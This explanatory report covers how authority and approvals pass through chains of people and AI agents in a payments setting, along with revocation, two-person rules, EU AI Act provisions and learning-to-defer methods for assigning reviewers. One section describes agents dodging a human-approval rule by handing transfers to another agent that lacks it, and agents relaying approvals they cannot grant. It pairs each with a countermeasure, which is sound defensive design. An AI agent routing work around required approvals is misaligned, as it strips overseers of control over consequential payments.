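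Revoking Ben's authority should also end any authority that Ana received through him. But if the finance director had separately authorised Ana to approve payments up to $20,000, she should keep that power. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose recording every minimal set of grants sufficient to support a given authority. When a grant ends, work that relied on it can continue only if another sufficient set doesn't include that grant, and the software must explicitly switch the work to that set. This switch prevents Ana from continuing to use Ben's revoked authority while appearing to use her own.

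Zhu and Wang mainly study work already under way. Suppose that on Thursday Ben approves a $15,000 payment scheduled for Monday, and on Friday the finance director revokes his authority. Ben can give no more approvals, but the payment is already queued. Zhu and Wang ran 17 tests of such situations without connecting to real outside services. When the software only cancelled a task, or only retired the authority behind it, an action scheduled earlier still went through. When the software also checked the authority at the point where the action takes effect, it rejected the action.

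Whether the company should stop Ben's payment depends on why it revoked his authority. If Carla came back early, his decision was valid when he made it and can stand. If the finance director found that he had stopped reading the requests, someone should recheck every action he approved that has not yet run. The person who revokes a delegation should therefore record the reason.

### Why authority never grows along a chain

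Several of these rules follow from the principle that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, expresses this as an authority intersection. If p₀ is the person on whose behalf a task starts and p₁ to pₖ are the agents that receive it in turn, the authority at the end of the chain is

authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

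An intersection of permissions contains only those that all participants share, so adding a participant can shrink it but never enlarge it. For example, if a manager may pay any supplier up to $50,000 and her agent may pay only approved suppliers up to $30,000, the agent can pay approved suppliers up to $30,000 on her behalf. If the intersection is empty, Besanson's system aborts the work.

For Carla and Ben, the chain in this formula has to consist of the grants themselves. The company gave Carla a $50,000 limit, and Carla gave Ben a $20,000 limit until Friday, so Ben's limit is $20,000 until Friday. His usual $5,000 limit comes from the company by a separate route and does not reduce this. If it were included, the intersection would be $5,000, and every delegation to a junior colleague would be useless. If Carla tried to grant Ben $60,000, the intersection would cut it to $50,000.

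The principle also shows why an absence differs from a conflict of interest. Carla's illness does not reduce her authority, so Ben can use what she delegated to him. If the supplier is her brother, she has no authority over that payment, and neither does anyone whose authority comes from her, even if she delegated it weeks earlier. It seems safer for Ben to get his authority from the finance director, because he would be deciding in Carla's place and might expect to answer to her when she returns. That concern remains even if her delegation was general and made too early for her to favour her brother through it.

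The mathematics here is simple, and the practical difficulty lies in the records and checks it depends on. Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. When every check was exact, SARC allowed no violations of its hard rules. When the simulation introduced errors into the checks or made enforcement fail, the remaining violations rose with the error rate. An out-of-date list of spending limits at Carla's company would be an error of this kind.

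### Approvals that pass through other agents

Agents can also get around an approval rule by handing work to each other. Suppose the payment agent needs human approval for transfers above $5,000 but can ask a bookkeeping agent, which has no such rule, to make them. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. Tripathi and colleagues prevent it by requiring approval for the whole chain of agents if any agent in it needs approval for the action.

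Their Lemma 6 states that delegation cannot bypass a required human approval. They prove this by noting that the algorithm sets a flag as soon as one participant requires approval, that no later participant can clear the flag, and that the algorithm checks it before letting the action proceed.

The lemma guarantees that an approval exists, but not that the right person gave it. If the system accepts Ana's click as evidence of approval for a $20,000 payment, the lemma still holds and the payment goes through. The software must therefore check that a reviewer is eligible before counting their approval. Tripathi and colleagues report that their implementation passes approval requirements only along its core paths, and that queues for delayed approvals, where a payment would wait after its reviewer had gone home, are still under development.

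The payment tool can be another weak point. Besanson warns that a tool may check only the credentials of the agent that calls it. If those credentials allow transfers of any size, only the approval screen enforces Ben's limit. Besanson proposes that the tool apply the authority of the whole chain.

An agent may also relay an approval that it has no power to give. Anthropic's constitution (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should treat such a message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible. The constitution also says that approval authority cannot expand as it passes down a chain.

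If the bookkeeping agent writes that Carla approved the $20,000 payment before she left, the payment agent should look for her decision in the approval record. The constitution guides a model's judgement, but that judgement can be wrong, so a payment system that blocks any payment without a matching record is a stronger safeguard.

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. If Ben approved a payment in Carla's place, the record of the decision would need to include Ben's name, Carla's grant of authority with its limit and expiry date, and the company rule that allowed her to delegate.

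### Replacing one of two approvers

A *two-person rule* requires two different people to approve an action before it runs. Suppose the company applies this rule to changes to a supplier's bank details, which fraudsters often try to alter, and Ben and Carla are the usual approvers. Carla falls ill after Ben has approved a change but before she has.

Someone other than Ben has to take Carla's place. Ben must not approve the change a second time, even if Carla has validly delegated all her authority to him, because the rule exists to obtain a second judgement and he has already given his. His second approval would catch no more errors, while another reviewer could, though perhaps fewer than the company hopes. An agent that answers on Carla's behalf would not count either, since the rule calls for two people.

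Software that counts roles instead of people can let one person give both approvals. Besanson describes two ways to combine the authority of several people. Under an "all-of" rule, everyone concerned must authorise the action, while under an "any-of" rule one of them is enough. SARC uses all-of by default, and a designer who wants any-of must declare it and define who qualifies. But if an all-of rule requires a payment reviewer and a senior reviewer, and Ben holds both roles while Carla is away, he could satisfy it alone. The software therefore has to compare identities and exclude the first approver from giving the second approval.

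Having a third eligible person from the start is safer than accepting a single approval while Carla is ill. A single approval would suspend the two-approval rule exactly when fewer people are watching, and a fraudster could wait for her to be absent. If each person is available 80% of the time, independently of the others, a team of two has both people available 64% of the time, while a team of three has at least two available about 90% of the time.

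### The two provisions in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule only for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as software that recognises a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If one of the two people is absent, a qualified colleague can take over, but the remaining reviewer cannot provide both confirmations.

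Article 26(2) applies to high-risk systems more generally. It requires an organisation that uses one to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article sets out no procedure for replacing these people, but its conditions apply to whoever has the task, so a stand-in presumably has to meet them too.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the wording of both articles unchanged but postponed their application. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the products in Annex I.

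If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The amendments may also weaken the general oversight requirements for some products. The new Article 2(13) lets the European Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already provides equivalent or better protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, an online copy of the official text). That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The exception concerns systems connected with products, so it should not affect the two-person rule for the biometric systems in Annex III.

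Carla's company would probably fall outside both provisions, because Annex III does not list paying supplier invoices. A company whose agent assesses people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants would have to take Article 26(2) into account when choosing stand-ins.

### Asking again after a refusal

Suppose Carla has returned, and an employee disputes Ben's refusal of the $4,000 payment for which he found no purchase order. The employee wants Ana to approve it instead. Ana has the authority to approve it and no stake in it, but it is harder to say whether she should be allowed to.

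If Ana's approval were enough, the refusal would have little effect. A company that passes refused payments to the next reviewer has in effect adopted an any-of rule, in which one approval overrides any number of refusals. Besanson considers such a rule unsafe if an organisation has not declared it. Reviewers may also take less care over a refusal if they expect a colleague to reverse it.

But reviewers also refuse legitimate payments, and a ban on asking anyone else would make those mistakes final. Ben might have overlooked a purchase order filed under the supplier's old name. After a mistaken refusal, a supplier might stop deliveries, or an employee might wait weeks for a refund. Ben may hardly notice these problems, but he would probably hear about a fraudulent payment he had approved. If nobody can overrule him, he has an incentive to refuse whenever he is in doubt.

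One compromise is to send the refusal and its reasons along with the action, and to let only someone with more authority reverse it. Here, Carla could overrule Ben but Ana could not. A rough calculation helps to test this. Take 1,000 payments, of which 20 are bad. Assume that each reviewer refuses 90% of the bad payments and 5% of the good ones, that reviewers judge independently, and that somebody appeals every refusal. (These figures are hypothetical.)

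| What happens after a refusal | Bad payments approved | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal is final | 2.0 | 49.0 |
| The agent may try two more reviewers | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| One appeal to a senior reviewer who is no more accurate | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| One appeal to a senior reviewer who refuses 98% of the bad payments | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Allowing a single appeal gets about 47 of the 49 wrongly refused payments approved. If the senior reviewer is no more accurate than Ben, it also lets through 1.8 more bad payments. The appeal is then worthwhile only if a bad payment costs less than about 26 times as much as a wrongly refused one. If a bad payment is a $4,000 fraud and a wrong refusal leads to a $100 late fee, the ratio is 40, and the company would do better to make refusals final.

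The appeal looks much better if Ben's reasons help Carla see what is wrong. If she refuses 98% of the bad payments that reach her, only about 0.4 more bad payments get through, and the break-even ratio rises to about 130. Ben's reasons therefore matter at least as much as Carla's rank. A reason such as "No purchase order, and the bank account was opened last week" gives her two things to check, so she doesn't have to start the review from scratch as she would after a bare refusal.

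Carla's rank is useful because it stops the agent from trying one colleague after another and limits the employee to one appeal at each level. But if Ben is the company's expert on a certain kind of contract, Carla may be the wrong person to overrule him, even though she outranks him. She should probably consult another expert first.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge independently, which is unlikely when both see the same documents. If Ben missed the purchase order because the agent had attached the wrong file, Carla may miss it too. She could also give his reasons too much weight, or give in to a manager who wants the goods.

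Appealing every refusal would also take a lot of Carla's time, which is already the scarcest. In the example, 67 of the 1,000 payments would go to her. The company can reduce this number by accepting an appeal only if a person files it and answers Ben's reason for refusing. That would stop the agent from filing appeals automatically.

The compromise should cover only valid refusals. If Ana returns a payment because it exceeds her limit, nobody has refused it, so the finance director or Carla can decide on it as usual. If Ben refused a batch of requests without reading them, a rested colleague of the same rank can review them, because there is no judgement to overrule.

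When Carla is away, an appeal against Ben's refusal goes to the finance director or waits for her return, and the payment stays blocked in the meantime. The delay can be costly, but a late payment is easier to put right than a fraudulent one. Emergencies may justify a different rule, as in Besanson's example of a hospital where any senior clinician can authorise an exception. Such an override should be in place before the emergency, with a list of who may use it, so that nobody can invent one to get past a refusal.

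## Choosing among the reviewers who remain

Carla is away, and two payments arrive together. One is for a long-standing supplier's monthly bill, and the other is for a new supplier under an unusual contract. Both are below $5,000, so Ana and Ben are eligible to review either, and each has time for one more.

In this hypothetical example, Ana is the better reviewer. Her chance of making the wrong decision is 0.05 on the monthly bill and 0.10 on the new supplier, while Ben's is 0.10 and 0.40. If the software gives Ana the monthly bill because she is more likely to get it right, Ben has to take the new supplier, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. If they swap, the expected number falls to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

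Ana is more accurate than Ben on both payments, by 0.05 on the bill and 0.30 on the new supplier. If she has time for only one more review, she should take the new supplier, where her advantage is larger. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, similarly argue that a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything should decide only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, though. If the contract were in a language neither of them reads and both were wrong 40% of the time, giving it to Ana would waste her time.

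### The assignment problem

With more actions and reviewers, the company has to solve an optimisation problem:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ × pᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every action i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ kⱼ for every reviewer j
- xᵢⱼ = 0 if reviewer j is not eligible for action i

Here cᵢ measures how bad a wrong decision on action i would be, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that reviewer j decides it wrongly. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if action i goes to reviewer j and 0 otherwise, and kⱼ is the number of further reviews j can do. The first condition gives each action to exactly one reviewer, and the second gives no reviewer j more than kⱼ actions. If there are more actions than the reviewers can take on in total, no assignment meets both conditions and some actions have to wait.

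Both errors cost the same in the example, but the answer can reverse when their costs differ. Suppose the monthly bill is $4,500, the payment to the new supplier is $700, and an error costs the full amount. Giving Ana the bill leads to an expected loss of 0.05 × $4,500 + 0.40 × $700 = $505, and giving her the new supplier leads to $520. She should now take the bill, because it is more than six times as large as the other payment.

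A single cost per action is also a simplification, since approving a bad payment and refusing a good one have different consequences. A fuller version of the expected cost of one review is

q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F

where q is the probability that the payment is bad, m the probability that the reviewer misses a bad one, M the cost of a miss, f the probability that the reviewer refuses a good payment and F the cost of doing so. Take a $4,000 payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent and a $100 fee for paying late. A reviewer who misses 10% of bad payments and refuses 5% of good ones costs the company $12.90 per review on average. A colleague who misses 20% but refuses only 1% of good ones costs $16.98. The colleague makes far fewer errors, 1.4% against 5.1%, so a company that ranked the two by accuracy would prefer the more expensive one.

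### Learning to defer

The software needs estimates of all these probabilities. Researchers in learning to defer, the branch of machine learning mentioned above, try to estimate them from past decisions. Earlier methods passed a case to a human whenever the model's confidence was low, whether or not the human was any better at such cases. According to Leitão and colleagues, David Madras and co-authors introduced learning to defer in 2018 to take the human's errors into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier to predict the answer and a "rejector" to assign each case to either the classifier or the expert.

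The company has already decided that a human should review each flagged action, so it needs the extension to several experts, in which the software also chooses the person. Leitão and colleagues described several obstacles to using it in practice. The methods of the time needed every expert's answer to every training case, so a team of five would get through only a fifth of its usual number of cases while collecting the data. These methods also chose the best person for each case separately, so if one analyst outperformed the rest on every case, they would have sent that analyst everything.

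A third obstacle is that many methods train the classifier and the rejector together, so the classifier may not learn the cases that humans will handle. If the analysts then become unavailable, the classifier has to decide those cases itself.

### DeCCaF and its nine synthetic analysts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, proposed a system called DeCCaF to overcome these obstacles. It has three components:

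1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A human expertise model estimates, for each analyst, the probability that they would decide the case correctly.
3. An assigner takes these estimates and the analysts' capacities and searches for the best assignment for a whole batch of cases. In training, expensive errors count for more than cheap ones.

The human expertise model needs only one analyst's decision per case. It takes the case and the analyst's identity as inputs, and learns from whether the analyst was right. If Ana has reviewed 3,000 payments and Ben a different 3,000, the model can estimate how Ben would have done on Ana's payments. Ordinary work produces such records, provided somebody later finds out the right answers. Because one model covers the whole team, Ana's errors can also improve the estimates for Ben if the two struggle with similar cases.

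DeCCaF uses capacity limits only when the assigner runs. Before each batch, such as a day's cases, the company enters how many cases each analyst can take. If Carla is ill one day, the company enters zero for her and doesn't have to retrain anything. This is probably DeCCaF's most useful feature for reassignment.

Alves and colleagues found no large public dataset with decisions by several reviewers, so they simulated the analysts. They started with a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, which were divided among nine synthetic analysts and the classifier. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application. Alves and colleagues ran 25 variations of each of six scenarios, which differed in how many applications the model flagged and in how much a missed fraud cost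 compared with a wrongly rejected customer.

They compared DeCCaF with random assignment and with a best-first rule, which sends each case to the reviewer with the highest estimated chance of being right, or the next best if that reviewer is full. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, in units where one missed fraud costs 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrong rejection | Random | Best-first | DeCCaF |
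|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 times | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 times | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. Compared with random assignment alone, the reduction ranges from about 1%, which is within the margin of error, to 19%. Best-first did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios, even though it used estimates of each analyst's skill.

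It's not clear which part of DeCCaF produced the gain. Best-first trained a separate model for each analyst and assigned cases one at a time, whereas DeCCaF trained one model for the team and assigned whole batches. Alves and colleagues attribute the gain to modelling the team jointly, but they didn't test that separately from the change to batch assignment. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, neither method could predict which cases an analyst would get right. Any gain there presumably came from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier, which a company can't do if it requires a human decision on every flagged action.

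### Later work on teams, missing answers and workload

Several methods newer than DeCCaF (2024) address the same obstacles. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, handle missing expert answers with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model to them. They also constrain how the work is divided among the experts and the model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) needs fewer expert answers because it asks only some of the experts about each training case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral model by using conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

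*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers choosing among experts whose availability changes. The software receives each case with a list of the experts on duty, chooses one of them or answers itself, and then gets feedback only on whether that choice was right. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but occasionally picks at random to keep learning about the others. For flagged actions, those random picks would have to be limited to eligible reviewers.

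Dang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the scores, that the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore shrinks with the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, which is slow for a small team. An expert in this model is also either available or not, so Ben counts the same whether he has room for one more review or ten.

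Limits on workload appear in FALCON, the fatigue-aware method of Zhang and colleagues, which has only one human. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give a rule for several reviewers that works on one case at a time. They prove that if each reviewer should handle a fixed share of the cases in the long run, the best policy sends case x to the reviewer a with the highest value of

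μₐ(x) − λₐ

where μₐ(x) is the reviewer's chance of being right on that case and λₐ is a "shadow price" for their time. In the opening example, put a price of 0.15 on Ana's time and none on Ben's. On the monthly bill, Ana scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and Ben 0.90, so Ben gets it. On the new supplier, Ana scores 0.75 and Ben 0.60, so Ana gets it. Any price between 0.05 and 0.30 leads to the same result, and the software doesn't have to see both payments before it assigns the first.

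Nobody knows in advance the right amount to subtract from each reviewer's estimated accuracy, so Wu and colleagues approximate it with a multiple of a running count. A reviewer's count rises when they get more than their share of cases and falls when they get less. With the multiple of 0.5 used in most of the experiments and a target share of one half, each case Ana receives lowers her score by 0.25 for the next one, and each case she doesn't receive raises it by 0.25 until the count is back at zero.

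Their analysis also shows that a reviewer's average accuracy is of no use once each reviewer's share is fixed. If Ana must take half of the payments, knowing that she is better overall doesn't help the company decide which ones to send her, because for that it needs to know which payments she is better at reviewing.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on images, text and tables, mostly with pairs of AI models and in one case with a human annotator and a neural network. The method made fewer errors than random assignment across all of these datasets. Collecting 100 cases and assigning them together reduced errors a little further but delayed the assignments. Very large batches did worse because the software learned from the results too late. This rule and the running count share a weakness: they control long-run shares, so Ana may be within her share for the month and still have no time this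 afternoon.

### Simple rules

Most companies will probably start with a simpler rule. A *round robin* gives each action to the next reviewer in a fixed rotation. A *least-loaded* rule gives it to the reviewer with the fewest actions waiting. *Matching by skill* gives it to the reviewer who seems best suited, though companies can define "best suited" differently.

The error rates from the opening example allow a rough comparison. Twenty payments arrive in random order within an hour, 14 of them like the monthly bill and six like the payment to the new supplier. Ana and Ben can review ten each.

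| Rule | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Round robin, or least-loaded if both work at the same speed | 2.55 |
| Best-first: Ana until she is full, then Ben | 2.55 |
| Ana gets the payments on which she is most accurate | 3.30 |
| Ana gets the payments on which she has the largest advantage over Ben | 1.80 |

Best-first does no better than the rotation, because Ana uses her ten reviews on whatever arrives first. The worst of the four rules gives her the payments on which she is most accurate, which fills her hour with monthly bills and leaves Ben all six new suppliers. The best rule gives her those six and four of the bills. Each time Ana takes a new supplier from Ben in exchange for a monthly bill, expected errors fall by 0.25, so the software doesn't need to sort the payments perfectly to do better than the rotation.

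A round robin works well only when the reviewers are about equally good and the reviews take about equally long. If two reviewers alternate and every second payment happens to come with a long contract, one reviewer gets all the long contracts. A fixed rotation is also predictable, so an employee who wants a lenient reviewer can wait for that reviewer's turn before making a request. Random assignment prevents this with little extra effort.

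Least-loaded assignment handles reviews of different lengths better, since a reviewer who is stuck on a contract receives nothing new. But it also sends more work to reviewers who rush. If Ben stops reading and approves each payment after 15 seconds, his queue is nearly always the shorter one, and the software sends him almost everything. A company that uses this rule should therefore limit how many actions one person can receive in an hour, however short their queue is.

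Matching by advantage needs more information than the other rules and can leave reviewers idle. If the company reserves Ana's time for new suppliers and none arrive before noon, she sits idle while Ben has a queue of monthly bills. Using the shadow price leaves her idle less than a strict reservation does, because the price falls while she has no work. All the rules need updating during the day because error rates rise as reviewers tire.

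### The Alibaba experiment

If Ana always takes the new suppliers and Ben the monthly bills, they become specialists. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that is relevant to whether they should. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024 on Taobao, a platform run by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standardised requests. These workers still handled all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent.

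Monitoring software escalated a supervised chat to the worker when the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The worker could also step in before the software did. In both cases, the same worker then finished the chat.

Overall, chats became 3.2% shorter, with no significant change in customer ratings or in how often customers came back with the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale in the chats that the agent was allowed to handle, and rose by 0.09 points in the others, which it had no part in.

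Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the control group had handled alone:

| What happened in the chat | Number of chats | Change in rating | Change in share of customers who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | none detected | none detected |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 954 | −0.93 | +6.0 percentage points |
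| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −0.86 | none detected |

Workers repaired technical failures well, although these chats took about a fifth longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers and sent them fewer messages after taking over, about 8.9 compared with 10.0 in technical cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the software transferred these chats too late, when the customer was already annoyed, and that workers made less effort because the chats seemed beyond saving.

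That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise the type or timing of escalation. The software picked out these chats *because* the customer was unhappy. The comparison chats were similar in characteristics such as the issue and the worker's experience, but many of those customers were presumably satisfied. Some of the drop in ratings would therefore have appeared no matter how early a worker stepped in.

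Wang and colleagues use the results to ask whether companies should use specialised supervisors or give every worker both kinds of work. Specialists might notice trouble earlier and step in more willingly, but they would spend their days with customers whom the agent had already annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Having workers do both seems to improve the chats that the agent can't handle. The supervising workers switched away from those chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. The pay rules may have contributed, since Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus for these chats but describe only payment by volume for the ones open to the agent.

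The experiment did not test specialisation, because every worker with an agent had both roles. It also used an agent from 2024, when such systems were much weaker, so the proportions of escalated chats are probably out of date. The same choice arises in reviewing payments, though the work differs from calming customers. If Ben never sees a new supplier, he won't get better at judging them, and his error rate of 0.40 will be a serious problem when Ana is ill. The company could deliberately send him a payment to a new supplier now and then. By the calculation above, each one adds about a quarter of an expected error, and less if Ana checks his decision before the payment runs.

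### When nobody knows the right answer

Everything so far assumes that the company knows its reviewers' error rates. Every case in the simulations had a known answer, but many flagged actions never get one. If Ben refuses a payment, the company may never learn whether it was fraudulent. If he approves a fraudulent payment, the fraud may come to light weeks later or not at all.

Leitão and colleagues discuss this problem, known as *selective labels*, in online shopping, where fraud can be discovered only in purchases that nobody declined. A reviewer who refused every purchase would have a perfect record because no fraud would get past them. Considering refusals and discovered frauds together is a partial remedy. For example, Ana and Ben might each receive a random selection of payments and refuse 7% of them. If six frauds later turn up among Ben's approvals and two among Ana's, Ana is probably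 the better judge.

This comparison becomes unreliable once the software assigns payments by advantage. In the opening example, the best assignment gives Ana the new supplier and Ben the monthly bill, and each has an error rate of 0.10 on the assigned payment. After a year of such assignments, their records would look the same, although Ana is better at both kinds of payment.

The software can also get stuck on a wrong estimate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the case to a human expert, and learns the right answer only if the expert reviews the case. If the model happens to do well on the first few cases of some kind, the system may stop sending that kind to the expert, and then nothing can correct its estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the model has the lowest accuracy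 consistent with the evidence, so it keeps sending cases to the expert until it has enough evidence to stop. However, Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their method does not help a company compare experts.

The same problem can affect reviewers. If Ben misjudges his first two new suppliers, the software might never send him a third, and his record would stay at two errors out of two. Here the software should err in the other direction and give a little-tested reviewer the benefit of the doubt. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every expert some randomly selected cases, which would also make the experts' records comparable again.

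Even with random assignment, estimating reviewers' error rates well takes a long time. To tell a reviewer who misses 10% of bad payments from one who misses 40%, a company needs roughly 32 bad payments for each of them, by the usual standards for statistical tests. If 2% of payments are bad, that means 1,600 reviews each, or 20 working days at ten reviews an hour. Telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one takes more than 400 bad payments each, and both reviewers might have changed by the time a company had seen that many. Most small teams can't measure individual reviewers' error rates precisely, so broad categories such as "known supplier" and "new supplier" are more realistic.

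The company can find out more quickly where the choice of reviewer matters by giving Ana and Ben the same 50 payments without showing either of them the other's decisions. This takes each of them about five hours. If they always agree on monthly bills, it makes little difference which of them reviews those. If they often disagree on new suppliers, the choice matters there, and a third person such as Carla can look into the disagreements to find out who is usually right.

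## Fairness to reviewers and to the people affected

Sharing out flagged actions fairly can mean giving reviewers fair shares of the work, or giving the people affected by the agents' actions equal scrutiny, so that similar requests have similar chances whoever reviews them. A company can achieve one without the other. If Ana and Ben each review ten payments an hour, their workloads look equal, but a new supplier could still have a 10% chance of a wrong decision from Ana and a 40% chance from Ben.

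### Equal counts, minutes or shares of capacity

Suppose four actions are waiting for Ana and Ben. One takes 30 minutes to review and the others take 10 minutes each. If each reviewer gets two actions, one of them works for 40 minutes and the other for 20. If each gets 30 minutes of work, one reviews a single action and the other reviews three.

Giving each reviewer the same number of reviews is easy to check, but it favours reviewers who rush. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets because they discourage scrutiny. Giving each reviewer the same number of minutes favours slow reviewers if the company counts the time they actually spend, because Ben can take 20 minutes over a 10-minute review and have all 20 count towards his share. Counting a standard time for each type of action avoids this, provided somebody keeps the times up to date.

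Shares can also be based on capacity, the time each person has for reviewing. If Ana has 40 minutes free and Ben has 20 because he also answers suppliers' calls, Ana should take the long review and one short one. Equal counts produced the same split, but here it matches the time they have.

Minutes of reading may not measure all of the work either. *On Fair Routing from Emergency Departments to Hospital Wards* (Mandelbaum, Momčilović and Tseytlin) describes this problem in a large Israeli hospital. A program called the "Justice Table" assigned patients to four wards in rotation, giving the smaller wards fewer patients. Even so, the smallest and fastest ward admitted the most patients per bed. Its beds were about as full as the others', and its patients were no more likely to return within three months.

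When the hospital staff discussed fairness, they agreed that every nurse and doctor should have the same workload. Keeping the wards equally full doesn't achieve this if patients stay longer in some wards than in others, because a bed's average occupancy equals the rate of admissions per bed multiplied by the average stay. If patients stay four days in one ward and six in another, and both are equally full, the first ward admits 50% more patients per bed. Its staff work harder, because admissions, discharges and the first days of treatment take the most effort.

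A similar measure for reviewers would add a fixed time for each action to the time spent examining it. If each action takes five minutes to open and record, the equal-minutes split in the example becomes 35 minutes for the reviewer with one action and 45 for the reviewer with three.

### Envy and taking turns

Ana and Ben may also dislike different reviews. Ana might enjoy reading contracts that Ben dreads, and a list of standard times wouldn't show this. Researchers in fair division therefore call a division *envy-free* if nobody, judging by their own standards, would rather have somebody else's share. An envy-free division is often impossible when tasks can't be split. If there is only one review to do and both people dislike it, whoever gets it will envy the other.

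*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), a dissertation, discusses a weaker standard called *envy-freeness up to one item*. A division of unwanted tasks meets this standard if anyone who envies a colleague would stop if they could ignore one of their own tasks. In the example, a reviewer with 40 minutes of work envies a colleague with 20. Ignoring the 30-minute review leaves 10 minutes, so the division meets the standard. If one reviewer had the 30-minute review and two 10-minute reviews, ignoring the longest would still leave 20 minutes against the colleague's 10, so the division would not meet it.

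Reviewers can always meet this standard by taking turns to pick the task they mind least, provided the burden of several tasks is the sum of their separate burdens. Suppose Ana picks first. She doesn't envy Ben, because she chooses before him in every round. Ben may envy Ana, but he minds each task he picks no more than the one Ana picks next, because hers was still available when he chose. Only his last task isn't followed by one of Ana's, so he no longer envies her if he ignores that task. In the example, Ben ends up with a short review and the long one. Without the long one, he has 10 minutes of work to Ana's 20.

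Reviews don't always add up in this way. Three payments under one contract take less effort to review together than apart, because the reviewer reads the contract only once. The tenth review of an afternoon may also be harder than the same review would have been in the morning. The dissertation gives an example with two people in which taking turns fails because the value of a share is not the sum of the values of its parts.

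Letting reviewers pick individual payments would be risky too, since Ben could choose the one from a friend's company. Letting them pick shifts seems more practical. Each Monday, Ana and Ben could choose their hours for the week, alternating who goes first.

### When skill brings more work

Suppose 20 payments arrive in an hour, and Ana needs four minutes for each while Ben needs six. Their decisions are equally good.

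| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the faster reviewer's hour first | 15 reviews, 60 minutes | 5 reviews, 30 minutes |
| Equal minutes | 12 reviews, 48 minutes | 8 reviews, 48 minutes |
| Equal counts | 10 reviews, 40 minutes | 10 reviews, 60 minutes |

If the company fills Ana's hour first, she gets no break while Ben has half an hour free. She could slow down to his pace and do 10 reviews instead of 15, while still being busy for the whole hour. Mandelbaum and colleagues describe the same incentive in large queueing systems. Sending each customer to the fastest free server keeps waits short, but eventually only the slowest servers have any idle time.

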